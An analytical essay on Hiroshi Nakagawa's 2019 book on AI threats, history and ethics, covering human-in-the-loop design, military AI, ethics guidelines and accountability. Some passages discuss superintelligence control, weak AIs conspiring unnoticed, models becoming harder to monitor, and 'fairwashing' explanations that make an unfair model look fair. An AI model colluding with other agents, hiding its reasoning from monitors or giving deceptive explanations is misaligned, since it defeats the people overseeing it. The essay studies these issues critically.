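# Hiroshi Nakagawa's "裏側から視るAI: 脅威・歴史・倫理" (AI Seen from the Back Side: Threats, History, Ethics, 2019)

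## What is the book, and how does its author tell the history of AI?

*裏側から視るAI: 脅威・歴史・倫理* (AI Seen from the Back Side: Threats, History, Ethics) is a 2019 Japanese-language book by the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa on the threats, history and ethics of AI. *Uragawa* (裏側), translated here as "back side", is an everyday Japanese word for the side of a thing that normally faces away from the viewer.

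When Nakagawa was writing, "AI" mostly meant machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older programs did. But much of the public debate was about machines that nobody had built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be as capable as people across most tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more capable. The Singularity is the supposed point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and goes on improving itself. Nakagawa calls the claim that highly capable AI may endanger humanity "AI threat discourse" (AI脅威論).

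Nakagawa came to these questions late, as an engineer. He took all his degrees at the University of Tokyo, finishing his doctorate in 1980, and went straight to Yokohama National University, where he rose from lecturer to full professor. In August 1999 he returned to the University of Tokyo, where he worked at the Information Technology Center until March 2018. The university's list of retiring staff, *平成29年度退職教員の紹介*, gives his fields as AI and privacy protection and names two of his books, a textbook on computer engineering from 1984 and one on machine learning from 2015.

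After Tokyo he joined the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) at RIKEN, a national research institute. He was a group director there in 2018 and 2019, a team leader from 2019 to 2024 and a visiting senior researcher in 2026, according to *Nakagawa Hiroshi 中川 裕志*, his entry in NII's database of publicly funded research. His team studied AI in society and the legal system. Its main concerns were privacy protection, explainability, accountability, trustworthiness and AI agents, according to RIKEN AIP's *Hiroshi Nakagawa (Ph.D)*, and it also followed data protection law in Japan and Europe. In February 2024 he presented to a government panel on consumer law. In his slides, *AIの開発・利活用の現状及び今後*, Nakagawa (2024) asked, among other things, whether companies break competition law when they all use the same pricing software and their prices converge.

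Nakagawa discussed threats, history and ethics in several shorter texts around 2019, and this account takes his views from them. The main ones are a set of slides dated 5 March 2019, *人工知能技術開発の現時点における倫理的問題の諸相* (roughly, Aspects of the Ethical Problems in AI Development Today); *PATH－AI*, his report on the first months of a research project; and a 2020 paper on AI ethics guidelines. They indicate what he thought around the time the book appeared, but they can't replace the book's own wording.

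### Extending people or replacing them

The slides open with a single slide on history. Under the heading "extension versus replacement", Nakagawa contrasts two aims for computing. One is to extend what a person can do, which he labels IA, for "Intelligent Assistance / Amplifier" (English writers usually say "intelligence amplification"). The other is to replace the person, which he labels AI. This label is a little confusing because the whole field is also called AI, and IA systems use the same techniques.

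Nakagawa takes the contrast from John Markoff, a longtime technology reporter at *The New York Times*, whose 2015 book *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in Japanese under a title that means "Is AI Enemy or Friend?". For the history itself, Nakagawa simply refers readers to Markoff's fourth chapter, which he calls splendid. The two founders in Markoff's history, John McCarthy and Douglas Engelbart, both ran laboratories near Stanford University in the 1960s. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, wanted machines that could do what people do, while Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted machines that would make people better at their own work.

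Nakagawa then asks whether the person is inside or outside the loop when a system carries out a task, a design question he says people have argued over in parallel with the first. If the person is inside the loop, the system is an extension of the person and the two work together, which he calls IA-like. He calls the arrangement AI-like if the system runs on its own and the person, outside the loop, only gives it orders.

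Suppose a company needs a Japanese contract translated into English. In one arrangement, software produces a draft, and a translator checks it against the Japanese, corrects terms, rewrites clauses and approves the result before the company receives it. The software's role is to make the translator faster. Engineers call this design "human in the loop". In the other arrangement, the company pastes the contract into a website, selects English and gets a finished text. The company only gives the order, and nobody is in a position to notice if the software has turned "shall" into "may".

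Extending human abilities also has a drawback. Nakagawa writes that people will have to change as IA systems grow more complex and capable. For example, checking fluent drafts for errors takes a different skill from writing them, and a translator who only checks may get worse at writing.

This is thin as history, but it shows that a translation engine's quality alone doesn't settle whether the translator keeps the job. The same engine serves both arrangements, so somebody has to choose between them, and Nakagawa is right to treat that choice as the starting point of a design. The slides don't mention that a better engine makes replacing the translator more likely, because paying a professional to check drafts that are nearly always right soon looks like a waste of money.

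A more familiar history of AI divides it into booms. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (The True Nature of AI Threat Discourse and the Coexistence of People and AI), Satoshi Kurihara described a third AI boom, led by deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). He thought it was settling into steady use and seemed to be escaping the "winter" that had followed each of the first two. This kind of chronology follows what the technology could do and how much people believed in it. Nakagawa's contrast is about what people wanted AI for, a question that applies to any of the three booms.

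Junichi Tsujii also wrote about loops in his 2021 essay on where AI technology should go, *Human-in-the-LoopのAI技術を目指して* (Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI). He recalled that when the AI research center he still directed opened at another national institute in 2015, people discussed the technology's potential by comparing it with human ability. That October, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional Go player.

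Nakagawa gave the history more space in "AI研究の歴史的経緯" (The Historical Course of AI Research), the fourteen-page opening chapter of *人工知能と人間・社会* (Artificial Intelligence, People and Society), a 392-page collection that Keiso Shobo published in February 2020. The contents list in Kyushu University's notice of the book, *人工知能と人間・社会* (2022), places the chapter first in Part 1, whose title means "The dream AI had, and the reality that followed". The chapter gives lawyers and philosophers an engineer's account of the research as groundwork. The later chapters are mostly about society, including how people take to new technology, whether they can be intimate with a machine, government by AI, and profiling.

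Nakagawa carried this historical interest into PATH-AI, the Japanese–British project he led from January 2020. One of its stated aims was to trace how people's feelings about AI had changed, and to compare the two countries by history, culture and generation. A group under Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo chose *Frankenstein* and the films *Metropolis*, *Her* and *Ex Machina* as candidates for study. The pandemic then delayed the joint work with the British side.

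### Where the examples come from

Nakagawa explains present-day AI with one diagram. A very large body of data goes into a learning system. He calls the data "teacher data" when they come with the right answers attached. The learning system produces a second program, the application system, which may be a classifier (it sorts things into kinds) or a predictor. A user gives this second program new data as a question and gets an answer. Deep learning gives the process its power. In the contract example, the learning system processes a huge stock of sentences paired with human translations, and the application system is the engine behind the website.

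Nakagawa's distinction between people inside and outside the loop covers only the time when a system is doing its task. The client of the automatic translation service sees no translator, but the system was trained on the old translations of a great many translators. They are outside the loop in his sense, since they take no part in the task while it runs and may not know that it is running. But when he asks who should answer for an accident, he counts the suppliers of training data among the people involved in an AI product, along with its developers, sellers and users. In PATH-AI, a group under the legal scholar Satoshi Narihara drew a similar conclusion about users. Because an AI system can keep changing as it learns from data during use, its developers cannot fully control the risks in advance, and the users who feed it data have some part in controlling them.

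### Money from the Pentagon

The slides return to history when they discuss military funding of AI. Nakagawa writes that much of the budget for AI research has come from DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. During the Cold War, large sums went into machine translation because the Americans wanted to read Russian documents easily and in bulk. The target language was always English, but the source language changed with America's rivals. After Russian, he lists Japanese (Japan being an economic competitor), Arabic and Chinese. DARPA also paid for a large part of the development of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

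The pattern is real, though the slides simplify it. Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated Russian-to-English translation by computer in 1954, four years before DARPA existed. In 1966 a committee advising the US government judged the results of such research poor, and American funding for it fell for years. Siri fits the pattern better, since it grew out of a DARPA project at the institute SRI International to build an office assistant that learns. It is also clearly IA. The military funded systems that help people as well as systems that replace them, so one cannot tell which kind a system is from who funded it.

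Nakagawa infers that because DARPA funded the research, the results have naturally gone into military technology, but he names no case. The inference is easy to accept for machine translation, because its purpose from the start was to read the other side's documents, but it would need some evidence for Siri.

Nakagawa thinks researchers need to settle their attitude to dual use, the term for technology that serves both civilian and military ends, because technology passes in both directions. In the past, he writes, military technology such as machine translation passed into civilian life. Now civilian technology passes to armies, and he adds that perhaps it always did. One of his examples is the theory of prime numbers, which was pure mathematics for centuries and now underlies widely used ciphers. His other example, drones, fits less well, because elsewhere in the same slides he gives attack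 drones a military origin, saying the United States developed them to spare its own soldiers after casualties in Vietnam had become a political problem.

Nakagawa regards the military use of AI as unavoidable. He argues that armies almost certainly use some of it already, and that so much of the technology is public that any country can catch up. His main argument compares AI with nuclear weapons. Everything in AI can take the form of information or data, he says, and nobody can stop information from spreading over the internet. Even nuclear technology leaked, and he cites the writer James Barrat's view that the Soviet Union got it through spies. The comparison understates AI's physical requirements. Training a large system also takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and a government can stop a shipment of chips at a border.

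### Systems that do both

Markoff's contrast between AI and IA works well for classifying intentions but poorly for classifying finished systems, because one system can serve several people who want different things from it. If ten translators are given a drafting tool and each works faster, the tool is IA for them. If their agency then finds that it needs only four of them, the same unchanged software is AI from the agency's point of view.

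A person's place in the loop can also become a formality. A translator who approves five hundred sentences an hour is still in the loop but is hardly translating. A person's presence doesn't settle the ethics either. Nakagawa objects to remotely piloted drones even though a soldier controls them, because that soldier runs no risk of death. He also writes that developers ought to bear some responsibility for a system, whether it replaces people or extends their abilities.

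Nakagawa has two categories of AI, while Kurihara has three: tool-type AI, autonomous AI and symbiotic AI, the last for systems that live alongside people. The third category at least gives the mixed cases a name, and it could apply to Nakagawa's own proposal for a personal AI agent. This is software that holds an individual's data, such as purchases, movements and medical history, and deals with the companies that ask for them. In the PATH-AI report, he says the agent supports the person's decisions about those requests or makes them on the person's behalf, guided by permissions the person gave earlier. The agent is IA as long as it advises, but when it answers a company by itself, the person is outside the loop, though it still acts in that person's name and on their past choices. By early 2020 Nakagawa had extended the plan to data from before a person's birth and after their death, when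 the person cannot be in the loop.

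## Which threats from AI does Nakagawa take seriously?

Nakagawa takes seriously the dangers of AI much less intelligent than AGI, such as trading programs that trigger one another and cheap drones that pick their own targets. He gives little weight to the threat of AGI or superintelligence, which first drew public attention to AI ethics. He thinks AGI is far off and doubts that superintelligence will come at all.

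### The Singularity as an idea that spread

In *Focuses of Recent AI Ethics Guidelines and Personal AI Agent*, Nakagawa (2020) treats the Singularity mainly as a topic of discussion. The paper's Japanese text traces that discussion to two books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). People inside and outside the field came to feel that AI would become a threat if it developed unchecked. Nakagawa thinks this feeling helped prompt the wave of ethics guidelines that began around 2016.

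The early guidelines fit his account. The Asilomar Principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, warn against assuming any upper limit on what future AI can do and ask for strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself. In the same year, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted a code of ethics with eight articles for its members and a ninth for AI, which requires an AI that is to become a member of society to be able to follow the code as the organization's human members do. Nakagawa points out that this only makes sense for an AI about as intelligent as a person, and he lists "AI itself" for this code in his table of whom each guideline addresses.

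According to Nakagawa, AGI then came to seem distant and superintelligence doubtful as people studied AGI and examined Kurzweil's ideas more closely. He cites no study for this, and his footnotes on Kurzweil and Bostrom are both shaky. In one, he says Kurzweil predicted AGI for 2045, but that is Kurzweil's date for the Singularity; Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029. In the other, he says Bostrom considers it very improbable that a superintelligence will rule over humanity, but worth guarding against because nobody could undo it.

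The footnote makes Bostrom's case sound like one for guarding against an unlikely disaster. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and that things could easily go badly without a special effort; one of his chapter titles asks whether doom is the default outcome. A reader of the footnote can drop the subject once the chance looks small enough, but Bostrom's argument gives a reason to work on control even to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away.

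### What twelve guidelines can show

Nakagawa's evidence for the change of mood is a table in the PATH-AI report. It has a row for each of twelve documents, running roughly from the Asilomar Principles to a White House draft on regulating AI, and a column for each theme, such as privacy, safety or military use. A circle means the document stresses the theme, and a triangle means it does so only in part. The last column gives the intended readers. He doesn't explain how much coverage of a theme a document needs to get a circle.

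According to a March 2020 poster on his team's work, Nakagawa helped write the Japanese Cabinet Office's principles, the communications ministry's guidelines on using AI, and *Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidelines of the engineering association IEEE.

One column of Nakagawa's table is headed "AI's threat and control", by which he means designing AI so that people can control it. He marks this theme as covered in the Asilomar Principles, the ministry's 2017 guidelines for developers, and version 2 of IEEE EAD, from December 2017. He writes that no guideline after version 2 takes it up. He infers that AI researchers had reached a consensus that AI that could threaten humanity is unlikely to arrive until the distant future.

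His own table doesn't fully support this. It has a circle in this column for the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, rightly, since they call for continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The White House draft gets a cross because it puts AI of that kind outside its scope, which isn't a prediction about whether such AI will arrive. The Partnership on AI, an industry body founded in 2016, has no mark in the column either, so the omission did not begin in 2018. The 2019 edition of IEEE EAD also has no mark for control, but Nakagawa's 2020 paper describes that edition's treatment of safety as being about whether AGI would be safe for humanity, so part of what disappeared from the control column had moved to the safety column.

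The bigger problem is that he interprets silence inconsistently. He takes silence about superintelligence as evidence that scientists agreed, but he gives political reasons for silence about weapons. Only three of the nine guidelines in the 2020 paper's table are marked as covering military use. He attributes this not to experts having stopped worrying about weapons, but to governments' interests clashing too openly for ethics to get far, Japanese guidelines habitually avoiding the subject, and IEEE's members including companies that make arms. He also suspects that some guidelines left out monopolies because the subject was awkward.

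The later guidelines also served different purposes. The OECD wrote its recommendation for governments, and the Japanese ministry's 2019 guidelines were for businesses and consumers already using AI. A shop owner choosing a chatbot can do something about privacy but nothing about superintelligence. Nakagawa partly concedes this when he writes that the debate had revealed many more pressing problems with present-day AI. That is a good reason to leave superintelligence out of a guideline, even if people disagree about when it will come.

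Better evidence on what researchers believed was already available. In 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. One question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine, by 2025. Respondents from Asia put the 50% chance about 30 years away, and those from North America about 74. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

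Only about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but they don't look like a consensus. Nakagawa could fairly have written that most researchers expected to wait decades. Even within his own project, the subject remained open. The PATH-AI report lists a March 2020 seminar on the world after the Singularity, which 160 people attended in Tokyo or online. Its theme was how humanity might use an intelligence explosion to overcome other large risks.

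He repeated the claim almost word for word in the project's final report, which covers work up to March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. By late 2026 control was again central to the debate. In November Andy Burnham warned in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a danger listed in the Asilomar Principles nine years earlier. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The drop in interest that Nakagawa noticed was partly real, but it didn't last, and it was a poor guide to how soon the problem would matter.

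### Weak programs acting together

Nakagawa did see one way to lose control of AI without superintelligence. His December 2019 slides, *AI倫理とエージェント* (AI Ethics and Agents), include what he calls a detour on the threat from AI that looks weak. He suggests that many weak AIs could conspire if they shared a language, and that people might not notice.

His example is the flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes. Software agents, some of them using AI, buy and sell shares in less than a second, faster than a human trader can step in. If something triggers a sale, other programs react to the falling price by selling too, and because the world's financial centres work in much the same way, the reaction can spread. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, the main American share index lost about 9% of its value and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

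Nakagawa rightly concludes from this that a set of programs can go out of control even when each of them has only a small effect, whereas discussions of AI ethics are usually about whether a single AI behaves well. American regulators traced the 2010 crash largely to one automated order to sell about $4 billion of futures, which other programs then amplified. The programs needed no shared language or common plan, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word. This makes the danger more ordinary than he suggests, and probably harder to prevent, because there is no plot to discover.

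Nakagawa proposes using another AI to watch the traders or the network from outside and raise the alarm when losses pass a set limit. He says it should be independent of the programs it watches, and people must be able to trust that it works. After 2010, stock exchanges adopted a simpler rule that anyone can check. They pause trading in a share when its price moves too far in a few minutes. But this kind of rule requires a number to monitor, and there is no single measure like a share price for a large group of AI agents writing emails and signing contracts.

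In Nakagawa (2023), *ChatGPTとの付き合い方* (How to Get Along with ChatGPT), a talk for university teachers, he also summarised warnings about language models from a statement by the Digital Humanism Initiative, a group based in Vienna. The risks include fraudulent emails on an industrial scale, fake news sites that governments or companies generate automatically, deepfakes, and software that explains to extortion victims how to pay. In all of these, the AI does what somebody tells it to do. The Initiative also lists good uses of AI, favouring tools that assist people over tools that replace them, which is Nakagawa's own preference for IA over AI.

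### Why he thinks armies will use AI

Weapons take up 11 of the 24 slides in Nakagawa's March 2019 set, more than any other subject. In a 2020 paper, he refers readers to the book for the ethics of military AI. According to the slides, armies can use AI to follow a battle, help choose a plan and identify targets. Nakagawa thinks nobody can prevent this, mainly because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, can spread over the internet as information.

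In *第２の軍事革命* (The Second Military Revolution), Hirata (2021) compares how one person might build a nuclear weapon and an AI weapon from scratch. For a nuclear weapon, the builder needs government permission to hold the materials, and even trying to get around this requirement is a crime. For an AI weapon, the builder can order a computer and parts by mail under a false name and download open-source code. Hirata estimates the initial cost of the AI weapon at between a few thousand and several hundred thousand yen.

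The war in Ukraine has tested the claim on a much larger scale. In the slides *戦争と技術進歩* (War and Technological Progress, 2026), Keishi Ono of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies puts Russia's 2025 drone production at three to four million. Each drone contains from a few dozen to about 300 chips, so even at the low end Russia needs something like a hundred million chips a year. It cannot make enough, so it smuggles in Western chips through places such as Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and strips others out of imported consumer goods.

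Nakagawa is wrong that everything in AI is information, but his conclusion still holds for small drones. Russia built millions of them even though sanctions made the chips harder to get. Large AI systems are different because they need specialised chips that can't be taken from washing machines.

Kurihara (2025), in *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (AI Robots Crossing the Border between Science Fiction and Reality), reasons similarly. He writes that people would ideally settle their disputes by talking, but others will use the technology, so in the end one has to use it too. He extends this even to judgement, where he expects AI to outdo people, though he worries that today's systems invent facts and that an enemy could slip them false instructions. Those worries matter a good deal here, because a weapon gives no advantage if an enemy can turn it against its owner.

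### Do ethical robots lose?

In response to proposals to build ethics into military AI, Nakagawa argues that a side whose robots behave ethically is certain to lose to an enemy whose robots ignore ethics.

This argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to soldiers, who already fight under rules. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cause needless suffering, and it requires precautions to limit harm to civilians. An army must follow these rules even when its enemy breaks them. Following them is a disadvantage, but it rarely decides a war, because numbers, equipment and supplies usually matter more. In 1991 military lawyers reviewed targets for the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and the coalition still won in six weeks because it was much stronger.

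Japan's military has since accepted such limits for AI, so it evidently doesn't think that ethics leads to defeat. Nakagawa noted in 2020 that Japanese guidelines contained nothing about AI weapons. Japan's Defense Ministry (2025), in *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン* (Guidelines for the Responsible Application of AI), set rules for its research on AI equipment, including drones and unmanned ships. The guidelines are meant to fit with international discussions in which humanitarian law applies to every weapon system and people keep an appropriate role. The ministry also wants companies to know in advance what it will accept.

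Nakagawa's argument works better against one particular limit, the requirement that a person approve each shot. If one side's drones wait for a human decision and the other side's don't, the slower drones may be destroyed while they wait. That gives both sides a reason to remove the person. The slides summarise the danger described in IEEE EAD that autonomous weapons could start firing at each other in a conflict nobody intended, and that the fighting would grow faster than people could follow. The mechanism is much the same as in the flash crash, but a war has no equivalent of an exchange that can pause trading.

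### Killing from a distance

Nakagawa objects to remotely piloted drones because their operators face no comparable risk of death. The same objection would apply to much of modern warfare. Artillery and submarine crews also kill people who cannot shoot back at them, and the law has never required equal danger. His more practical objection is that fighters are hard to tell from civilians at a distance, especially if they dress as civilians. An autonomous drone has to make that distinction by itself.

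He says this leads to an army that constantly records people's faces and movements, builds a history of each person's behaviour, and searches those histories for patterns that suggest a fighter. The army can then attack people who fit such a pattern before they have attacked anyone.

Suppose a city of a million people contains 1,000 fighters, and the system classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly. It will flag 990 fighters and 9,990 of the 999,000 civilians. About ten out of every eleven people on the list are then innocent, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

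A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one. If most people on a list are civilians, there is plenty of doubt about each of them, so matching a pattern cannot be enough to justify attacking someone. The United States, which used armed drones heavily in the years before Nakagawa's book, has not joined the protocol.

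### Swarms, terrorists and the treaty talks

A swarm of drones can attack from every side at once, which makes it far more destructive than the same drones attacking one at a time. Nakagawa notes that version 2 of IEEE EAD recommended banning swarms of autonomous weapons, and asks what would happen if terrorists combined cheap drones with AI from the internet. IEEE wanted engineers to design weapons that terrorists and dictators could not misuse. Nakagawa calls this unrealistic, and he is surely right about software that anyone can copy and edit.

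Large drone swarms were still mostly a prospect in the war in Ukraine. Ono says that nearly 16,000 drones flew together at one event in October 2025, but that for now each military drone needs its own operator. Weapons with some autonomy already exist, however. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues list examples for land, sea and air, including a 57-kilogram drone and an aircraft of about 2,500 kilograms.

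Governments discuss such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Nakagawa objects that it limits how armies use weapons but leaves manufacture to each country. This is mostly fair. Masahiro Kurosaki, in *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制* (Science, Technology, Innovation and International Security Law), separates the legal questions about using autonomous weapons from those about developing them, and the law does cover both. The 1977 protocol requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful while they are still developing it. But each country checks its own weapons, so a government can usually get the answer it wants.

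The talks have moved slowly, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In 2023 the CCW's members told an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one military power can block the result. Partly for this reason, 166 countries voted at the UN General Assembly in December 2024 for additional talks in New York.

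Nakagawa expected little from this. His 2020 paper describes the CCW as a place where national interests clash too openly for ethics to count, and adds that countries which banned AI weapons would still need a defence against terrorists who used them. The March 2020 poster calls military use a political problem and says one cannot naively declare it banned. He contrasts this with the Asilomar Principles, which he says simply demand a ban on autonomous lethal weapons. The principles actually ask only that countries avoid an arms race in such weapons.

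Nakagawa is too pessimistic when he infers from the technology's spread that it will be used. Kawaguchi, in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察* (A Study of Future Military Technology and Arms Control), agrees that people will turn civilian technology into autonomous weapons, but concludes that countries, companies and research institutes need several layers of rules on development and use. Countries have limited a weapon based on widespread technology before. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, even though lasers were already in every CD player.

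Blinding lasers were easy to give up, though, because armies had other ways to win battles. Drones have become one of the main ways to fight, especially for the weaker side. By Ono's figures, Ukraine entered the war with 900 tanks against Russia's 2,900, and mass-produced drones helped make up the difference. A country in that position won't give up drones, but it might accept narrower rules, such as a ban on software that selects people as targets without a human decision.

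## What does Nakagawa ask of AI ethics?

Nakagawa mainly asks that people be able to find out who is responsible when an AI system does harm. He thinks this is getting harder because AI systems are becoming black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output.

### Who knows how the system works?

A machine learning system's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and printing them out explains very little. In the March 2019 slides, Nakagawa writes that the people involved, from developers to users, may already no longer understand such systems. Each of them sees only a part, so a company that sold a million photographs may not know what product they went into, and the product's buyer has never seen the photographs.

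According to his 2020 paper, fault is easy to assign when an operator makes an obvious mistake. But an operator can do everything correctly and still get a bad result, because the system is complex and may keep learning. It may then be impossible to tell whether the system's designer or the maker of a tool the designer used is at fault. Insurers have the same problem when they write a policy.

Nakagawa therefore wants the law to settle in advance who is responsible for accidents. This is the most practical idea in the slides, because such a rule can work without anyone examining how the AI works inside. Nakagawa doesn't propose a particular rule, but a law could, for example, make the operator of a delivery robot pay anyone it injures, and leave the operator to recover the money from the manufacturer. In PATH-AI, Narihara's group looked to the law on accidents and defective products to divide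 responsibility between developers and users, so that both have a reason to control the risks.

He was less keen on new legislation. In slides from 2022, *AIのトラストに係るEUの法制度* (The EU's Legal Framework for Trust in AI), he asked whether Japan should make binding law for AI and answered "No". Yet in 2020 he had argued that developers want advanced technology or products that sell, don't always welcome ethics guidelines, and may ignore them unless governments apply some compulsion. These positions are consistent only if existing law is nearly enough. By August 2026, companies were using AI agents that could delete databases and advise patients, and in *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) still described the law as unprepared for them.

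### Decisions that people should keep

Nakagawa thinks it is more fundamental to decide what people may never delegate to AI. Here he follows version 2 of IEEE EAD. The slides give war, the death penalty and other matters of human life as examples. The 2020 paper is narrower, and mentions the decisions to start a war and to sentence someone to death.

The broad version would cover too much. It would apply to a car's emergency brake, which also acts on a matter of life and death, though nobody wants the brake to wait for a person. It would also rule out any drone that fires by itself, although Nakagawa thinks military use of AI is unavoidable. The narrow version is workable because both decisions are rare and slow, and already belong to identifiable people, such as a cabinet or a court. But it leaves out nearly every decision that AI is likely to take over.

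For more ordinary decisions, he wants people to be able to object and a human to answer them. His slides of February 2020, *AIの利活用を巡る課題* (Issues in the Use of AI), include a cartoon in which a worker asks why she has to do an impossible job and is told that the AI decided she should. Nakagawa warns that if people can't complain about AI that someone is misusing, they may in effect lose free speech and human rights. He points to Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. He says that in practice the company should disclose the data it used about the person, and a human should be accountable for the result. He expects trade secrets and confidentiality duties to make this difficult.

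People do use software to avoid responsibility. Nakagawa mentions a man who announced that he would not hire applicants from a certain country. When he was criticised, he apologised and said that AI had produced the statement.

### What disclosure leaves out

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its software rated her a bad risk. For Nakagawa, transparency means that the bank can disclose the past loans the system learned from, the data it used about her, the result, roughly how data moved through the system, and who developed and financed it. This could help her a lot if the bank had her salary wrong. But if the data are correct, she could read thousands of other people's loan records and still not know why the bank turned her down. Letting her read those records would probably also be a privacy problem, which the slides don't discuss.

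Nakagawa therefore asks for an explanation of why the result is valid, fair and legitimate, in a form that users who aren't specialists can understand and accept.

Even a clear explanation can't show that a result is fair until somebody decides what "fair" means. In the 2020 paper, Nakagawa observes that many guidelines call for fairness but few define it. Once people have chosen the attributes on which a system must be fair, such as sex, race or age, engineers can use well-studied methods to make it so. They also have to adjust for data that indirectly reveal those attributes, as an address can reveal race. But Nakagawa warns that methods like affirmative action can easily cause reverse discrimination, and refers readers to chapter 5 of the book on this point.

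### "Responsibility to explain"

The usual Japanese translation of "accountability" is *setsumei sekinin* (説明責任), literally "responsibility to explain". Nakagawa thinks this translation is misleading, a point he credits to Takehiro Oya, a legal philosopher at Keio University. According to the slides, "accountability" means explaining who takes responsibility, more than having a responsibility to explain.

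Nakagawa objects in 2020 that Japanese speakers use *setsumei sekinin* (accountability) as if giving an explanation were enough to fulfill the responsibility. A bank manager can read out a statement about a refused loan without correcting the decision or compensating anyone. Nakagawa's idea of accountability includes a responsible party, a way to compensate victims, a duty to report harm, and steps to limit further harm. Transparency is a means to this accountability, so if the law makes the operator responsible, for example, the most useful records are those that show how the operator ran the system.

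Taken literally, Oya's correction goes a little too far. In *accountability の意味と意義について（2）* (On the Meaning and Significance of Accountability), Kutsuma defines accountability as a responsibility that generally comes from delegation and whose performance should be checked through an explanation to whoever delegated the task. Explanation is therefore essential, but it has a specific audience and purpose. An organisation that names a culprit without giving an explanation may only have found a scapegoat. The English word is hardly clearer. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) finds that writers on AI use it in widely different ways.

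Japanese officials have mostly avoided the old translation in their AI guidelines. The communications ministry wrote "accountability" in Japanese script (アカウンタビリティ), and the Cabinet Office's principles gave both terms. Oya sat on both panels, according to a 2024 interview at Keio. The government's guideline of December 2025 also uses the borrowed word and lists it separately from transparency, according to the ministry's 2026 white paper. The borrowed word avoids the misunderstanding, but it may mean little to people who don't know the English one.

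### Why he turns to trust

Nakagawa thinks explanations that ordinary users understand are extremely difficult to produce. Showing how a system's internal variables change helps only its developers. He reports that research on explaining systems from the inside had made little progress, so researchers had begun to imitate them from the outside with simpler models. One kind is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. For the loan, the first question might be whether the applicant earns more than four million yen, and the next whether she has ever missed a payment. Anyone can follow these steps to the answer, but the tree only approximates the original system, and the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with the real decision.

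So users rely on trust instead. Nakagawa means something closer to social confidence, though engineers often use the word for a machine that runs without breaking down. A company can earn trust by showing how its system handled many similar cases, or by disclosing the system's record in use. People also rely on established sciences such as medicine, and on licensed experts. Japan's medical and bar examinations let people trust a doctor or lawyer whose work they can't judge, provided they trust the state that runs the examinations. Accidents will still happen, so Nakagawa also proposes compensation, for instance through insurance.

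The 2019 edition of IEEE EAD lists technical conditions for trust, such as reproducible results. Nakagawa suspects that ordinary users care more about the company's record, such as whether its systems have caused accidents and whether it compensated the victims properly. That sounds right, but a good record is weaker evidence for software than for a surgeon. The company can replace the software overnight, and the new version may fail in cases that the old one handled well.

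Nakagawa's survey of guidelines fits this sequence. He marks transparency and accountability from the ministry's 2017 guidelines onward, but trust only from 2019. In the PATH-AI report, he suggests that people saw the need for transparency and accountability intuitively, and turned to trust after learning how hard these were to build. The 2019 date for trust is less clear than it looks, because he writes that version 2 of IEEE EAD and the Cabinet Office's principles both use "trust" loosely, without defining it, but he marks trust only for the Cabinet Office's principles.

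Oya's group within PATH-AI worked out when each remedy makes sense. If users know enough to judge the work, transparency is enough. If the provider knows more and the task is routine, an examination or licence can establish competence beforehand. If users want many different things or conditions change quickly, nobody can test everything in advance, so the provider has to justify the results afterwards. A chatbot that answers questions about both tax and chest pain is an example of this last case.

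The group also traced the history of the legal trust in medieval England. A landowner whose heir was a child would transfer the land to a friend, who promised to hand it over when the child grew up. If the friend kept it, the ordinary courts could do nothing, because the friend legally owned the land. Heirs petitioned the king, and a separate body of law developed that made the arrangement dependable by forcing such friends to keep their promises.

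### Can trust replace scrutiny?

Nakagawa's comparison with doctors suggests that a system still needs to be examined after people come to trust it. Patients can trust doctors without checking them only because examiners and courts do some of the checking. Giving up checking altogether can also harm users. Kurihara (2026), in *AI Ethics*, a book on whether people and AI can build a relationship of trust, warns that excessive reliance on AI weakens people's own thinking.

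The checkers can't simply accept a system's explanations either. Nakagawa's team had demonstrated why by 2019, and its March 2020 poster calls the practice "fairwashing". The researchers started with a model that discriminated and generated many simpler models to explain it, balancing accuracy against apparent fairness. They could then pick an explanation that made the unfair model look fair, as a bank could with its decision tree.

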